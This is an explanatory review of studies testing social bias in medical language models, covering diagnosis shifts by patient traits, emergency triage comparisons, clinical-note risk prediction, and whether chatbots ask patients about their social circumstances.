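*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese language models' diagnoses with experts' preferred diagnoses in 19 cases. Changing the patient's sex, income, education or other traits significantly moved the experts' diagnosis up or down the model's list in 11 cases each for Qwen and Baichuan, and in five for Ernie. In a case of anxiety or panic attack, Qwen put the experts' diagnosis in its top three 98.3% of the time when the patient had little education, but 30.8% when the patient was highly educated. It's hard to think of a medical reason for such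 a large gap. But some social details do change the probabilities. For example, a homeless patient with a cough is more likely to have tuberculosis, and a single preferred diagnosis would be a poor standard for judging how a model uses that kind of detail.

Researchers can also describe the same circumstance favourably and unfavourably. Zhang (2026) did this for 32 details in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, using 220 emergency visits and GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. For three quarters of the details, the two wordings led to significantly different urgency ratings. For some, both wordings moved the rating in the same direction, so the model seems to have reacted to the topic itself, regardless of how it was described. Researchers who tested only the unfavourable wording could mistake that reaction for prejudice.

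But several of Zhang's wordings contain medical information. The uninsured patient "reports delaying care due to cost concerns", and someone who has delayed care may well be more seriously ill. A model could therefore be correct to rate this patient as more urgent.

A model may also get the urgency right and still give advice the patient can't follow. In interviews for *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), peer workers, who support others with mental health problems, described models that recommended services in another town with "no bus routes". *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans* warns of the opposite fault, a plan that dwells on a family's lack of money and puts practical help with access after the treatment advice. A count of changed recommendations would miss the first fault,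 because the model gives everyone the same advice. Such a count might also treat useful help with transport as bias.

epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for consumers, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Race, gender and barriers to access had no significant effect on its 960 triage recommendations, though the test collected far fewer answers than Omar's team did and could have missed small effects. A patient without a car needs urgent care as much as anyone else, so the urgency level should stay the same. But the level doesn't show whether the tool helped the patient work out how to get to care.

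### Triage tests with known outcomes

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, tested three open-source language models against what later happened to real patients, rather than against opinions about the right answer. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they took emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts, and paired patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival but only one of whom later deteriorated. The models had to pick the patient more likely to get worse, and without any added details their accuracy was well above chance.

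The researchers then added a single detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate and checked whether the model switched its choice to the other patient. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

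The harm was also 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points greater with stigmatising phrases than with neutral ones. For example, the researchers compared "17 visits in the past 12 months" with "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" with "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy". These pairs differ in meaning as well as tone, but knowing that a patient injected heroin today gives little reason to make them wait, because they may have a serious infection or be about to stop breathing.

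The LACE index, which predicts readmission, counts recent emergency visits as a sign of higher risk. The language models seem to have treated the same visits as a reason for less concern. Both could be right, because readmission within a month is a different outcome from deterioration after arrival. But it seems more likely that the models had learned the attitude of tired staff towards "frequent flyers", patients who often come to the emergency department.

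The experiment can't show whether knowing that a patient is a frequent visitor improves predictions. The researchers attached that detail to the patient in each pair who was going to get worse, so any loss of priority was bound to be a mistake. If frequent visitors really deteriorated less often than other patients who looked equally ill, a model that gave them lower priority would be wrong in these pairs but right more often than not in a normal waiting room. To find out, researchers could run the model on patients who really are frequent visitors, with and without that fact, and see which version predicts deterioration better.

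The pairs also made it easy for a model to change its choice, since both patients looked equally ill. Most patients in a waiting room differ more in severity, so a single phrase would probably change their order less often. But a large emergency department has many patients of similar severity, and those who visit most often would face the same penalty each time.

### Adding notes to coded data

A hospital can also use a language model to process the notes, then combine its output with diagnoses and laboratory values in an ordinary prediction model. Notes contain more about the patient's social circumstances than codes do, but an improvement in predictions would not by itself show that the social information was responsible.

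Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, tested this by predicting death among 33,721 intensive-care patients from the first 24 hours of data. They also assessed fairness across groups defined by age, ethnicity and insurance, using two measures on which lower figures are fairer. One compares how often the model is wrong in each group, and the other compares each group's shares of true cases and false alarms.

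| Data in the model | AUC | Gap in error rates | Gap in true cases and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded data | 0.83 | 2.08% | 5.20% |
| Notes | 0.93 | 0.82% | 4.80% |
| Both, simple average | 0.93 | 1.39% | 6.91% |
| Both, adjusted for fairness | 0.94 | 0.44% | 4.25% |

The model was much more accurate, and somewhat fairer, with the notes alone than with the coded data. Averaging the two sources did not raise AUC further and made the model less fair on both measures than using the notes alone. The team got the best results by training the model to reduce the gaps between groups and giving more weight to the fairer sources.

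Hooman and colleagues suggest that the notes did well partly because they contain implicit social context. They didn't test this, since their comparisons removed all the notes at once. Notes in intensive care also record how ill a patient looks and whether the family has agreed to stop treatment, which would predict death very well without any information about income or housing. The accuracy may also be inflated. The same method predicted long stays with an AUC of 1.00, which is hardly believable from one day of data and suggests that information from later in the stay had leaked into the inputs.

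The gain was smaller in *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), where adding physicians' notes raised the AUC by about 2.3% for death and 3.0% for readmission. The paper attributes the larger gain for readmission to behavioural and discharge-related risks that the codes don't capture. This explanation is plausible, but better use of the codes can also make up for missing notes. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) added published medical knowledge to the coded data and predicted readmission about as well as models that read notes. The Nashville researchers found something similar earlier when they weighted the items of the HOSPITAL score separately.

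To tell whether a gain comes from social content, researchers would need to compare three models: one given only codes, one given codes and notes with the social sentences deleted, and one given codes and complete notes. The difference in accuracy between the last two would measure the value of the social text. Another approach is to extract specific social facts from the notes and add only those to the codes.

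Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *NLP-enriched social determinants of health improve prediction of suicide death*, which studied 197,581 US veterans who had left psychiatric hospitals. Adding coded social and behavioural factors raised the AUC by about 3%, both in an ensemble of traditional models and in a newer model built for health records. Adding factors that software had found in the notes raised it by nearly 2% more. The newer model's final AUC was 0.64, up from roughly 0.6. Mitra, Chen and colleagues' *Predicting Suicide Among US Veterans* (2024), which covered nearly three million veterans, also found that such factors improved three kinds of suicide prediction model.

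This is the best evidence that social content in notes can improve a prediction, though the category also includes behaviour, so some of the gain may come from facts such as drug use. In the ensemble model, the gain from notes has a confidence interval of 0.1% to 3.3%, so the true effect could be negligible. Adding the factors made both models fairer, but the team compared results by gender, which doesn't show whether predictions improved for homeless or poor veterans.

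So far, the evidence on readmission shows only an association. *Mining Social Determinants of Health for Heart Failure Patient 30-Day Readmission* (2025) used a language model to find social facts in notes, and found that patients with limited transport or little social support were more likely to be readmitted. The study doesn't show that adding these facts would improve a model that already has the clinical data. Some of them appeared in few notes, which would limit any gain.

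### Whether models ask about a patient's life

A language model that talks to patients could fill those gaps by asking, but current models ask little without being told to. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tests models in simulated consultations where the patient's record holds facts that the model can request. DeepSeek, which asked the most, requested roughly a third of the available examination findings and 11% of the symptom details, but only 3–4% of the medical history and about 1% of lifestyle facts. The lifestyle category covers smoking, alcohol, drugs, living habits, sexual history and prevention. Income and family support aren't on the benchmark's list, so a model could get a perfect score without asking about either.

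Models also tend to give advice too early. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave three models four cases in which the patient's first message was vague or played down the problem. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and case, the model recommended care at home before the patient had answered any questions. This never happened when the researchers instructed the models on how to handle a first contact, but the models still didn't reliably find out the decisive facts.

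*CARE-Bench* (2026) found the same haste in triage, where many models accepted vague descriptions without asking clarifying questions. According to the paper, premature reassurance may stop a patient from disclosing more. For example, a homeless patient who is told to rest at home might not mention that he has no home.

Recent models respond well to what patients volunteer. In one conversation from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a caregiver mentioned a past parasitic disease, allergies and possible exposures, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra explained what each might mean. In another, a patient in a hurry asked GPT-6 Sol to focus on what to do next, and the model gave the next steps and ended the conversation without asking about several relevant changes in the patient's near vision. These are single conversations about medical history, but failing to ask would cause more trouble with money or housing,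 which patients are less likely to bring up.

Developers could design assistants to ask about a person's situation before answering, and users might welcome it. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe a Google assistant they built to do this. In a randomised, blinded comparison, people rated it as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary assistant. The ratings don't show whether its advice was safer or whether it asked about social details.

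*Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health* describes a chatbot built to ask about social circumstances. A clinical social worker played 27 invented patients, and three members of the research team rated the conversations, often giving top marks on several criteria. The social worker had a script and no reason to hide anything, but real patients who hide a need on a questionnaire may also hide it from a chatbot.
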